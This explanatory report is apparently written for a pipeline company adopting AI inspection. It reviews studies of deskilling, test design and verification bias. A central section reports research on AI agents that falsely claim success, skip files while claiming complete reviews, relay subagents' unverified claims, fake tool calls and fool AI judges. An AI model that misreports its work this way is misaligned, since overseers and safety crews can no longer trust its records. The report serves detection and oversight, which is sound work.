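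If the fall was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did almost half of their procedures without the AI, and three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors came to rely on the software and searched with less motivation and focus when it was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was marking it. If so, the fall was caused by reduced attention and may be quick to reverse, but it would still have affected patients examined without the AI.

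Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

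| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure | Odds ratio, unaided after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds ratios in the table are not adjusted for patients, because unadjusted ratios are available for both studies. The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on. No change between the periods before and after AI use was statistically significant, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

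The less experienced doctors seem to have gained more than four points in unaided work, which does not fit an odds ratio of 1.03. The discrepancy arises because the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, and all three had below-average detection rates from the start. If every doctor had repeated their first-phase rate, the last-phase mix would have produced 35.8%. The odds ratio compares each doctor with their own earlier results, so it leaves out this change in the mix.

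### Whether the two studies conflict

The Polish study reports deskilling and the Norwegian study reports none, but a true fall of three or four percentage points would fit both sets of data. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the lower end of the interval for the odds ratio, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to 23.1%, or about five points, and the upper end corresponds to a rise to 30.7%. The upper end of the adjusted Polish interval corresponds to a fall of a little over two points. A direct test of the difference between the two unadjusted odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

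The Polish and Norwegian researchers also counted different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per procedure before AI was introduced and 0.063 after, so any adenomas the Polish doctors missed were probably mostly minor. If those were smaller than 5 millimetres, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same loss.

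The timing of the test may matter most. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues tested theirs after removing the AI, and averaged the results over a phase in which most doctors did around 100 or more unaided procedures. A doctor who searched carelessly for the first week and then recovered would hardly affect that average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after the AI is removed. For a company worried about a sudden outage, the timing used by Budzyń and colleagues is more relevant, because an unprepared team would be doing the work in the first days without the AI.

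A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over so long a period for reasons unrelated to the AI. The same objection applies to their own trial, which had no group that worked without AI throughout.

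The studies make it plausible that doctors' unaided detection falls modestly during a period of part-time AI use, but they give little reason to think that a few months of such use destroys an experienced doctor's skill. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. All the doctors also kept practising, those in Poland every week and those in Norway by returning to entirely unaided work. These results therefore cannot reassure a company whose inspectors have read only flagged images for three years.

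### Newcomers who learn with AI

The best experiments on whether AI keeps people from developing a skill come from outside medicine, where researchers can more easily assign learners to AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with neither. Students with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Those with the hints did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. Practice results alone would have hidden the harm from the first assistant and suggested a gain in skill from the second that the exam did not show.

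Adults with professional experience can have the same trouble when the material is new to them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the task significantly faster. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

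Other trials show that the damage is not inevitable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores on a supervised exam by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. It came mainly from people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. The same paper reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

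This pattern is consistent enough to be useful to anyone who trains new inspectors, but it is weaker evidence than the trials' main results. The researchers assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the two kinds of assistant themselves. All these experiments also covered short courses of study, whereas an inspector takes years to learn the work.

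The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors are the closest case to newcomers in safety-critical work. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Doctors at that stage might well improve over that time without any help, but these doctors did not improve measurably. Without a group of similar doctors who never used the AI, it is impossible to know whether the AI held them back or they had already reached their level.

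### Performance when the AI is wrong

The studies so far compared people with AI and people without it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied what happens when people have AI and it is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes their experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed 10 intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants always saw vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw the AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

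AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases with and without AI. They did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse, on cases that nurses without AI found easy. A loss of 100% means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases at all, and a larger loss means that they tended to mistake one for the other.

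The AI's notes did little to help, even when they contradicted its own prediction. Further analysis suggested that the participants did not reliably notice when the AI was wrong, rather than that they had stopped trying or consciously left the decision to it. They could judge the same cases correctly without the AI, so their failure to catch its errors within a single session is not evidence of lost skill. Most were students and none was treating a real patient, so the size of the effect may be different on a ward.

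An average would have hidden these losses. If we take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and suppose that the AI misleads people in one case out of ten, the average result is a gain of about 43%. An evaluator who saw only that figure might recommend the system without knowing about the losses. Sánchez also cites studies in which doctors reading images did much worse when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and another in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. A company should therefore report separately how well people catch the AI's errors, and should not rely on training alone to make sure they do.

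### Designing a local test

None of these studies can give the pipeline company a figure for its own inspectors, but they show what a local test needs.

The company has to measure the *baseline* before the AI goes live, as the Polish figures show. Shadow mode is a good time to do this, because the AI does not yet affect the inspectors' work. The company needs images of pipes whose true condition it knows from another source, such as excavation or ultrasonic measurement of the pipe wall, and these should include images that neither the AI nor the inspectors flagged. It also needs two sets of similar difficulty, since inspectors may remember images from the first test. If half the inspectors take set A first and the other half take set B first, any difference in difficulty between the sets roughly cancels out.

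After deployment, the inspectors read *unaided cases* with the AI fully off. The share of defects, the screen and the time allowed should match the baseline. People may try harder in an obvious test, so the company could mix the test images into normal work, after telling the inspectors that it does this from time to time. The software then has to exclude these images from the repair orders and the annual statistics, so that crews don't dig up pipes based on five-year-old photographs.

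Inspectors are worth testing twice, on the first day without the AI and again after two weeks of unaided work. A quick recovery would suggest that they missed defects at first because of poor attention or unfamiliarity with working unaided, and the company could plan for a slow and cautious first week of any outage. If they are still missing defects after two weeks, they have probably lost knowledge and need training.

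A *comparison group* shows what would have happened without the AI. The company could randomly choose five inspectors to start using the AI in January and five to start in July. Suppose that by June the first group has dropped from finding 90% of defects to 80%, while the second group, still without AI, has dropped from 90% to 87%, perhaps because a new camera takes worse pictures. The AI then accounts for about 7 of the 10 points. The two groups should not share images or discuss the AI's marks. The company should also compare each inspector with their own baseline, so that inspectors leaving does not distort the result, as it could have in Norway.

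To measure *error-catching*, the company adds images that it knows the AI got wrong and shows inspectors the AI's output. Some images should have a false flag and others a defect the AI missed, because people can be good at rejecting false flags but poor at noticing missed defects. Real past errors are better than invented ones. If errors are much more common in the test than in daily work, the inspectors will become suspicious and do better than they normally would. In approval mode, the company can leave out the images with missed defects, since inspectors would never see them.

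Asking people how well they are doing cannot replace measuring their performance. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with too few cases will probably miss a real decline, and a manager may then read "no significant change" as good news. For a comparison of two proportions, the usual formula for the number of cases in each period is

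n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate before and p₂ the rate after. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For the Polish decline, p₁ is 0.284 and p₂ is 0.224. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.377, the squared difference is 0.0036, and the first factor is about 7.85. The result is 823 cases in each period.

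| Fall to detect | Cases in each period |
|---|---|
| 28.4% to 22.4% | 823 |
| 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,426 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 |

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the first row to about 1,100. The Polish study had 795 and 648 procedures, somewhat fewer than the formula gives. With that many procedures, only an observed fall of about 4.5 points or more would have been statistically significant, so the study could have detected a smaller true fall only by overestimating it.

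The formula also suggests that Pedersen and colleagues may have planned too few procedures for the Norwegian trial. They planned 688 for each group in each phase, to detect a rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power. The formula gives about 1,375, twice as many, and with 688 the power is only about 50%. They later raised the total to 5,000, or about 833 per group and phase, and calculated the power as 87%, but the formula gives about 59%. The experienced doctors ended up doing more than 1,000 procedures in each phase, enough for about a 75% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall. The less experienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase, so their chance was about 45%.

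A company that wants reassurance should look for more than the absence of a statistically significant fall. It can decide in advance what decline would be unacceptable, say five points, and require the confidence interval for the change to rule out a decline that large or larger. If the rate stays at 28.4%, the company needs about 1,280 cases in each period for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. To attribute a six-point fall to the AI by subtracting a comparison group's change from the AI group's change, it needs about 1,700 cases per group in each period. If it randomly assigned a large number of people to the groups, it can instead compare the groups after deployment, which takes about 820 cases in each.

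The pipeline company can test inspectors on known defects, but defects are rare. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of defects found, it needs 197 readings of defective images in each period, about as many as its whole network produces in a year. It can get 200 by having ten inspectors each read the same 20 defective images. At the natural rate of 2%, a test with 20 defective images would need 1,000 images in total, as many as each inspector read in a year before the AI was introduced. If the company raises the share of defective images to 10%, each inspector needs to read only 200 images. The inspectors will then expect more defects than they would in real work, so the company can use the results to compare periods but not to predict how many defects the team would find during an outage. It should also count false flags on the clean images, because an inspector who flags every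 image will find every defect.

This calculation assumes that each reading is independent, but ten inspectors reading 20 defects each do not give 200 independent readings, because some inspectors may lose a lot of skill and others none. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per inspector and ρ is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between inspectors in how much they have changed. If ρ is 0.01, each of the ten needs to read about 25 defects instead of 20. If ρ is 0.05, each needs to read about 1,250, which is impractical. A small team cannot make up for its size by reading more images, so several companies with similar pipes might do better to pool their tests.

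The results for one person are even less certain. Suppose the pass mark is 17 defects out of 20. An inspector who really finds 90% of defects will fail about 13% of the time, and one who finds 75% will pass about 23% of the time. One such test is a reasonable basis for offering an inspector more practice, but a poor one for removing him from the work or certifying that he can do it alone.

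## When an AI system reports success it has not achieved

A test of the pipeline inspectors depends on the company's record of what crews found when they dug up the pipe. If an AI system wrote that record, the company also has to check whether it is true. *False success* is an AI system's claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it has not. It is one source of overreporting, though an operation's statistics can also mislead when every entry is true.

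### How an agent produces its report

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model use tools, such as a database search or a command that issues a work order. The model generates a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far, and the model generates its next step from all the text. When the model generates a message that requests no tool, the software usually treats the task as finished and passes the message on as the report.

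An AI agent's final message is often right because tool results influence it, but nothing in the process checks the message against what actually happened. A pressure gauge can also be wrong, but its needle moves because the pressure changes. An agent may write "pressure test passed" because a tool returned that result, or because reports on such jobs usually end that way.

Training may make false claims of success more likely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) suggests that if graders can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it, a model can get as much reward for the account as for the work, and may get less if it admits the work is incomplete. The paper does not test this explanation.

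### Kinds of false success

In the simplest case, the agent reports an action it never took. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686, when a single check of the database would show no record of a refund.

An agent may also do only part of the work but report that all of it is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged software changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still open. Someone who checked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

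Sometimes an agent infers the final result from an intermediate check. Another agent in the same study tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung the next time the user tried it.

An agent may also repeat another agent's claims without checking them, for example when a main agent hands parts of a task to *subagents* and passes on their reports. At the pipeline company, one agent might read the contractors' repair reports and another might write the monthly summary from its output. An auditor who compared the summary only with the first agent's output would find that they agree, even if both were wrong.

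### How often it happens

Advani studied two sets of simulated tasks in which a program checks the outcome. In one, tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Advani found 1,730 failures in 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 616 of these failures, or 35.6% of them and 6.2% of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed success. Advani classified the messages by searching for set phrases, and a human check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases.

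The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share also varied by setting, from just under half in the airline and retail tasks to 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may therefore discourage false claims, but Advani had only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and could not rule out that other differences between the settings explained the result.

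In AppWorld, agents do tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, then write "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Excluding runs that stopped without a status, the other two designs failed 1,879 tasks and wrote "success" on 1,425 of them (75.8%). Of all 3,510 runs by these two designs, 41% ended in a false success.

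Someone who reads the status field needs to know how often a "success" entry is wrong. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those entries were false. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably fail less often. The two excluded designs are still a useful warning to buyers of maintenance software, who should ask whether its completion field can ever show a failure.

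Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on long but feasible work. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files in five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as covered if the log of tool calls showed that the model had seen at least one line unique to it.

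Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs. They claimed a complete review in 409 of these and did not mention the gap in another 213. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading. The two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers would know to look further. The rates come from only five tasks. The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead agents to falsely claim a complete review, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents overclaim in easier work.

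Yang and colleagues examined real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They collected cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, and 56 of those relied on an intermediate result. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken. The sample includes only errors that a developer noticed, so it probably underrepresents errors that are hard to notice.

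To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the agents' logs. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. These claims include wrong counts and faulty technical explanations, so at most 37.2% of the reports falsely claimed success.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of failed or incomplete work | Share of all runs or reports |
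|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | 616 false successes | 35.6% of 1,730 failures | 6.2% of 9,876 runs |
| Advani, AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,425 false successes | 75.8% of 1,879 failures with a status | 41% of 3,510 runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | 622 misleading reviews | 80.4% of 774 incomplete reviews | 54.6% of 1,140 runs |
| Yang and colleagues, random sample | 162 reports with an unfaithful claim | Not measured | 37.2% of 435 reports |

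An agent that reports most of its failures as successes may still make few false reports if it rarely fails. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 work orders, fails on 20 and reports success on 15 of those. It has misreported three quarters of its failures, but those 15 orders are only 1.5% of the 995 it reports as done. A company could be told either that this agent rarely fails or that it hides most of its failures, and both descriptions would fit. Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on what the orders are for.

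Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not wanted. These posts contained 6,623 separate complaints, of which 679 (10.3%) were about agents misreporting their own actions. People post about problems they notice and find annoying, so these counts do not measure how often agents misreport. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often were not the ones most common on Reddit. The users tended to rate failures as more serious if they expected them to be hard to notice, and misreported actions were among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

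People also sign off on unfinished jobs, but none of the four studies measured how often they do this in the same work, so the results can't show that an agent's records are worse than the human records they replace.

### What developers have found

When AI developers release a new model, they publish a *system card* describing its tests and known problems. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work, and rates most of these behaviours as low in severity. In one case from internal use, the model edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, when a script had only inserted the expected answer.

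OpenAI also reran real ChatGPT conversations with the new model and predicted that it would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. This figure is relative, so it does not show how many reports are false. The prediction is also uncertain, because when OpenAI checked its simulation of GPT-5.5 against that model's actual traffic, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

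Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that people who tried the model before its release complained of incomplete work and unsupported claims, some based on data the model had made up. Anthropic also measured a substantial improvement in how readily the model disclosed bad or lazy work. This fits the results of Smyth and colleagues, in which Opus 5 was the least likely model to give a misleading report of a review it had not completed, though it still did so for 59% of those reviews.

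Anthropic had another AI model review a draft of the card. The reviewer pointed to internal reports that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them, and Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents on six models in another 1,200 runs. Agents that had to use subagents covered more files, but those that still missed some failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

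A company's instructions can contribute to false reports. In a September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. This is a reason to check whether an agent's instructions push it to confirm that a job is closed, though the finding is not specifically about completion reports.

### Why a second AI may miss it

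A company that can't read every report may ask a second model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best judge scored 0.64, even though the judges could usually see the tool results as well as the agent's messages.

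The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated confident messages as more complete than admissions of failure, whatever the outcome. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification did not raise it further. A simple statistical classifier based on words and phrases common in false successes scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

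Advani also reports that the classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison appears unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At that higher rate, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could find only 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which does not depend on this proportion, but its lead is smaller than the 72% and 13% figures suggest.

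The AppWorld results are weaker evidence. Advani gave the judges only failed runs, half of them honestly reported, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time would have scored 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 does not show that they miss false success. The classifier scored 0.95, but its test runs were also all failures. It learned to distinguish agents that had written "success" from agents that had written "fail", which the status field already records.

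Yang and colleagues had much better results with a second model. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and check each one against the agent's log, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found earlier. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When the same model was given the same log but only a general request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Looking for specific errors seems to help a great deal, but the researchers compared two whole procedures and can't say which part made the difference. They also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

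A detector of this kind is only as reliable as the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence that agents had faked tool calls. A company should therefore log what its agent's tools actually did, using software that the agent can't alter. Even an accurate log will not show whether a valve is open if no tool checked it.

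### From software to equipment

The four studies concern software and office tasks. None covered maintenance logs, inspection records or shift handovers, so none provides a rate for this kind of pipeline work. Yang and colleagues studied real work, but only in public software projects, and they say it is untested whether their findings apply even to companies' private software. Most of the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected also came from communities concerned with coding or with running language models.

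The way agents produce reports does not depend on the subject, so it carries over to safety-critical operations. An agent that summarises twelve hours of logs for the next shift does much the same work as the agents that reviewed files for Smyth and colleagues. It could skip some of the logs and still write a summary that seems complete, and the incoming crew would have little reason to suspect a gap. Summaries of inspection records carry the same risk, especially if there are many files and most of them are dull.

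Maintenance logging differs more from coding. A coding agent can often test its own work with one command, whereas a maintenance agent may know about a repair only from a crew's message or a contractor's form. It may therefore make fewer false claims about its own actions and more claims that it infers or relays. Errors are also likely to last longer. The developer whose plugin hung found out at the next attempt, but nobody might notice for years that a buried pipe had not been repaired.

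Some differences help the company. Pressure sensors and position switches can supply evidence that the agent did not write, and many sites already require a second person to sign for critical work. The low rate in Advani's telecoms tasks is weak evidence that such checks help. The signature is useful only if the second person checks the equipment rather than the agent's summary.

Ready-made detectors are unlikely to work well in a new setting. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best average score was 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised it to 0.83. To collect such examples, the pipeline company would have to establish the true outcome of many jobs, including failures, and would have to dig to check buried pipe.

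### Checking one maintenance record

Suppose a crew at one of the pipeline company's pumping stations replaces a relief valve, which opens to release pressure before the pipe bursts. An agent collects the paperwork and closes the work order with the entry "Relief valve replaced, tested and back in service." A supervisor checks each part of the claim.

| Claim | The agent's evidence | Check against the equipment | Finding |
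|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | The crew's message | Serial number on the installed valve | True |
| Tested | A certificate from the workshop | The test bench's own log for that serial number | True |
| Back in service | None; the agent inferred it | Position of the isolating valve between the pipe and the relief valve | False: the isolating valve is closed |

The crew closed the isolating valve to do the job safely and nobody reopened it, so the new relief valve works but can't protect the pipe. A judge that read only the agent's documents would find two genuine ones and might accept the whole entry. A stricter judge would find no support for the last part but couldn't tell whether it was true. The supervisor can find out by looking at the isolating valve. Until someone opens it, the entry should read "Replaced and tested; isolating valve closed; not in service", and the work order should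 stay open.

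## When an operation's own statistics overstate success

The check on the relief valve shows whether one entry is true. A company that checked every entry this carefully could still publish misleading totals, because a total depends on which cases people examined and how they counted them. This can happen without anyone lying, most easily when the company looks for defects only where the AI has flagged them.

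### Checking only what the AI flagged

Suppose crews dig at all 400 places that the pipeline AI flagged in a year and find 160 defects and 240 stretches of sound pipe. Nobody rechecks the other 9,600 images, so the company has no record of the 40 defects the AI missed. An analyst who calculates the AI's sensitivity from these records divides 160 defects found by 160 known defects and gets 100%, but the true figure is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

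This error is *verification bias*, which arises when people check mainly the cases that a test has flagged. A two-by-two table shows how this happens.

| | Defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 160 | b = 240 |
| Not flagged | c = 40 | d = 9,560 |

The true sensitivity is a / (a + c). Now suppose the company checks a share v of the flagged images and a share w of the unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group. On average it finds va defects in the first group and wc in the second, so the sensitivity among the checked images is

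va / (va + wc) = a / (a + (w/v)c)

If the company checks both groups at the same rate, w/v is 1 and the apparent sensitivity equals the true sensitivity. If it checks unflagged images less often, it undercounts the AI's misses. If it checks none of them (w = 0), the apparent sensitivity is 100%, however many defects the AI missed. Checking a few unflagged images doesn't help much if the analyst simply pools them with the flagged ones. If the company checks all the flagged images and 5% of the others, the apparent sensitivity is still about 99%.

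The same records greatly understate the AI's *specificity*, the share of sound pipe that it correctly leaves unflagged. The true figure is 9,560 out of 9,800, or 98%, but among the checked images it is 0 out of 240. Only the share of flags that are right, 40%, is undistorted.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which scales each group back up to its full size. If n₁ is the number of flagged images, p₁ the share of the checked ones that show a defect, and n₀ and p₀ the same quantities for unflagged images, then

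corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example from cancer screening. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as the others in their group, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

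The correction assumes that nothing except the flag influenced which cases people checked. If inspectors pick unflagged images that look suspicious, they will find more defects than a random sample would contain, and the formula will overestimate the misses. If they pick pipe that is easy to dig up, the formula could overestimate or underestimate the misses.

Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias, and another of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had the bias. Those studies are old, but the reason for the bias remains, since checking a negative result costs money and usually finds nothing.

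### Auditing the images nobody opened

To use the correction, the pipeline company needs p₀, so it has to audit some unflagged images. Suppose it takes a random 5%, or 480 images, establishes the true condition of the pipe in each, and finds two defects. The estimated rate, 2 in 480, happens to equal the true rate, 40 in 9,600.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed defects runs from about 5 to 144, so the AI's sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 97%. If the AI missed 40 defects, about one in eight such audits would find none of them. The formula would then give a sensitivity of 100%, even though the result would be compatible with as many as 73 missed defects.

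Cronin and Vickers show that a single missed case can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In their scanning example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises it from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test, with 435 participants, that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In their simulations of a screening programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test, the corrected results were about as precise as those of a study of 100 people who all had the test.

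The number of missed defects the audit finds therefore matters more than the number of images it covers. The company can find more missed defects by reading more images or by looking where misses are likely. Suppose it knows that the AI performs poorly on a new pipe coating, which appears in 600 of the unflagged images. These images contain 30 of the 40 missed defects, and the remaining 9,000 contain the other 10. The last row of the table shows an audit of all 600 and a random fifth of the rest.

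| Audit of unflagged images | Images read | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% interval | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 480 | 2 | 40 | 5 to 144 | 53% to 97% |
| Random 10% | 960 | 4 | 40 | 11 to 102 | 61% to 94% |
| Random 25% | 2,400 | 10 | 40 | 19 to 73 | 69% to 89% |
| All 600 with the new coating, 20% of the rest | 2,400 | 32 | 40 | 32 to 66 | 71% to 83% |

For the same amount of reading, the risk-weighted audit gives a narrower range than the random one and finds 32 defects that crews can repair, instead of 10. The analyst has to scale up each group separately, which gives an estimate of 40 (30 from the first group, plus 2 × 5 from the second). Treating all 2,400 images as one random sample would give 128.

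The random fifth is essential because, if the company read only the images it was worried about, it would learn nothing about misses it had not thought of, which it has no other way to find. A company that can't read 2,400 images in one year can combine five years of 5% audits and get about the same precision, provided neither the AI nor the pipe changes much in the meantime. New software versions will often change the AI too much for this to work.

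All these figures assume that the audit classifies every image correctly. If inspectors audit by rereading the images and spot only half of the defects that the AI missed, the estimates will be about 20 misses and a sensitivity of 89%. Defects that an AI overlooks may well be hard for people to see too. So the auditors should at least have the locations shown in a sample of the images they consider clean checked by excavation or ultrasonic measurement.

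### Counting agreement as correctness

Digging is expensive, so a company may prefer to treat its inspectors' decisions as correct. If an inspector confirms a flag, the software counts the AI as right. The resulting agreement rate is cheap to produce and always up to date, but it reflects the inspector's judgment as well as the AI's.

In approval mode, three quantities determine the share of flags that inspectors confirm: the share of flags that are right (P), the share of right flags that inspectors confirm (s), and the share of false flags that they confirm (f).

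agreement = P × s + (1 − P) × f

The company sees one number but has three unknowns. Suppose inspectors make no mistakes at the start, when agreement is 40%, and agreement rises to 45% over two years. Two quite different histories would explain that increase.

| | The AI has improved | Inspectors have become less critical |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 400 | 400 |
| Flags that are right | 180 | 160 |
| False flags that inspectors confirm | 0 | 20 |
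| Confirmed flags | 180 | 180 |
| Agreement | 45% | 45% |
| Defects that nobody flagged | 20 | 40 |

A company's dashboard can show the same rise in agreement between inspectors and an AI whether the AI has become more accurate or the inspectors have begun to confirm its findings more readily. Inspectors who confirm everything produce 100% agreement, as a flawless AI would. Both changes can happen together, and the first might lead to the second, since people have less reason to doubt an AI that is usually right.

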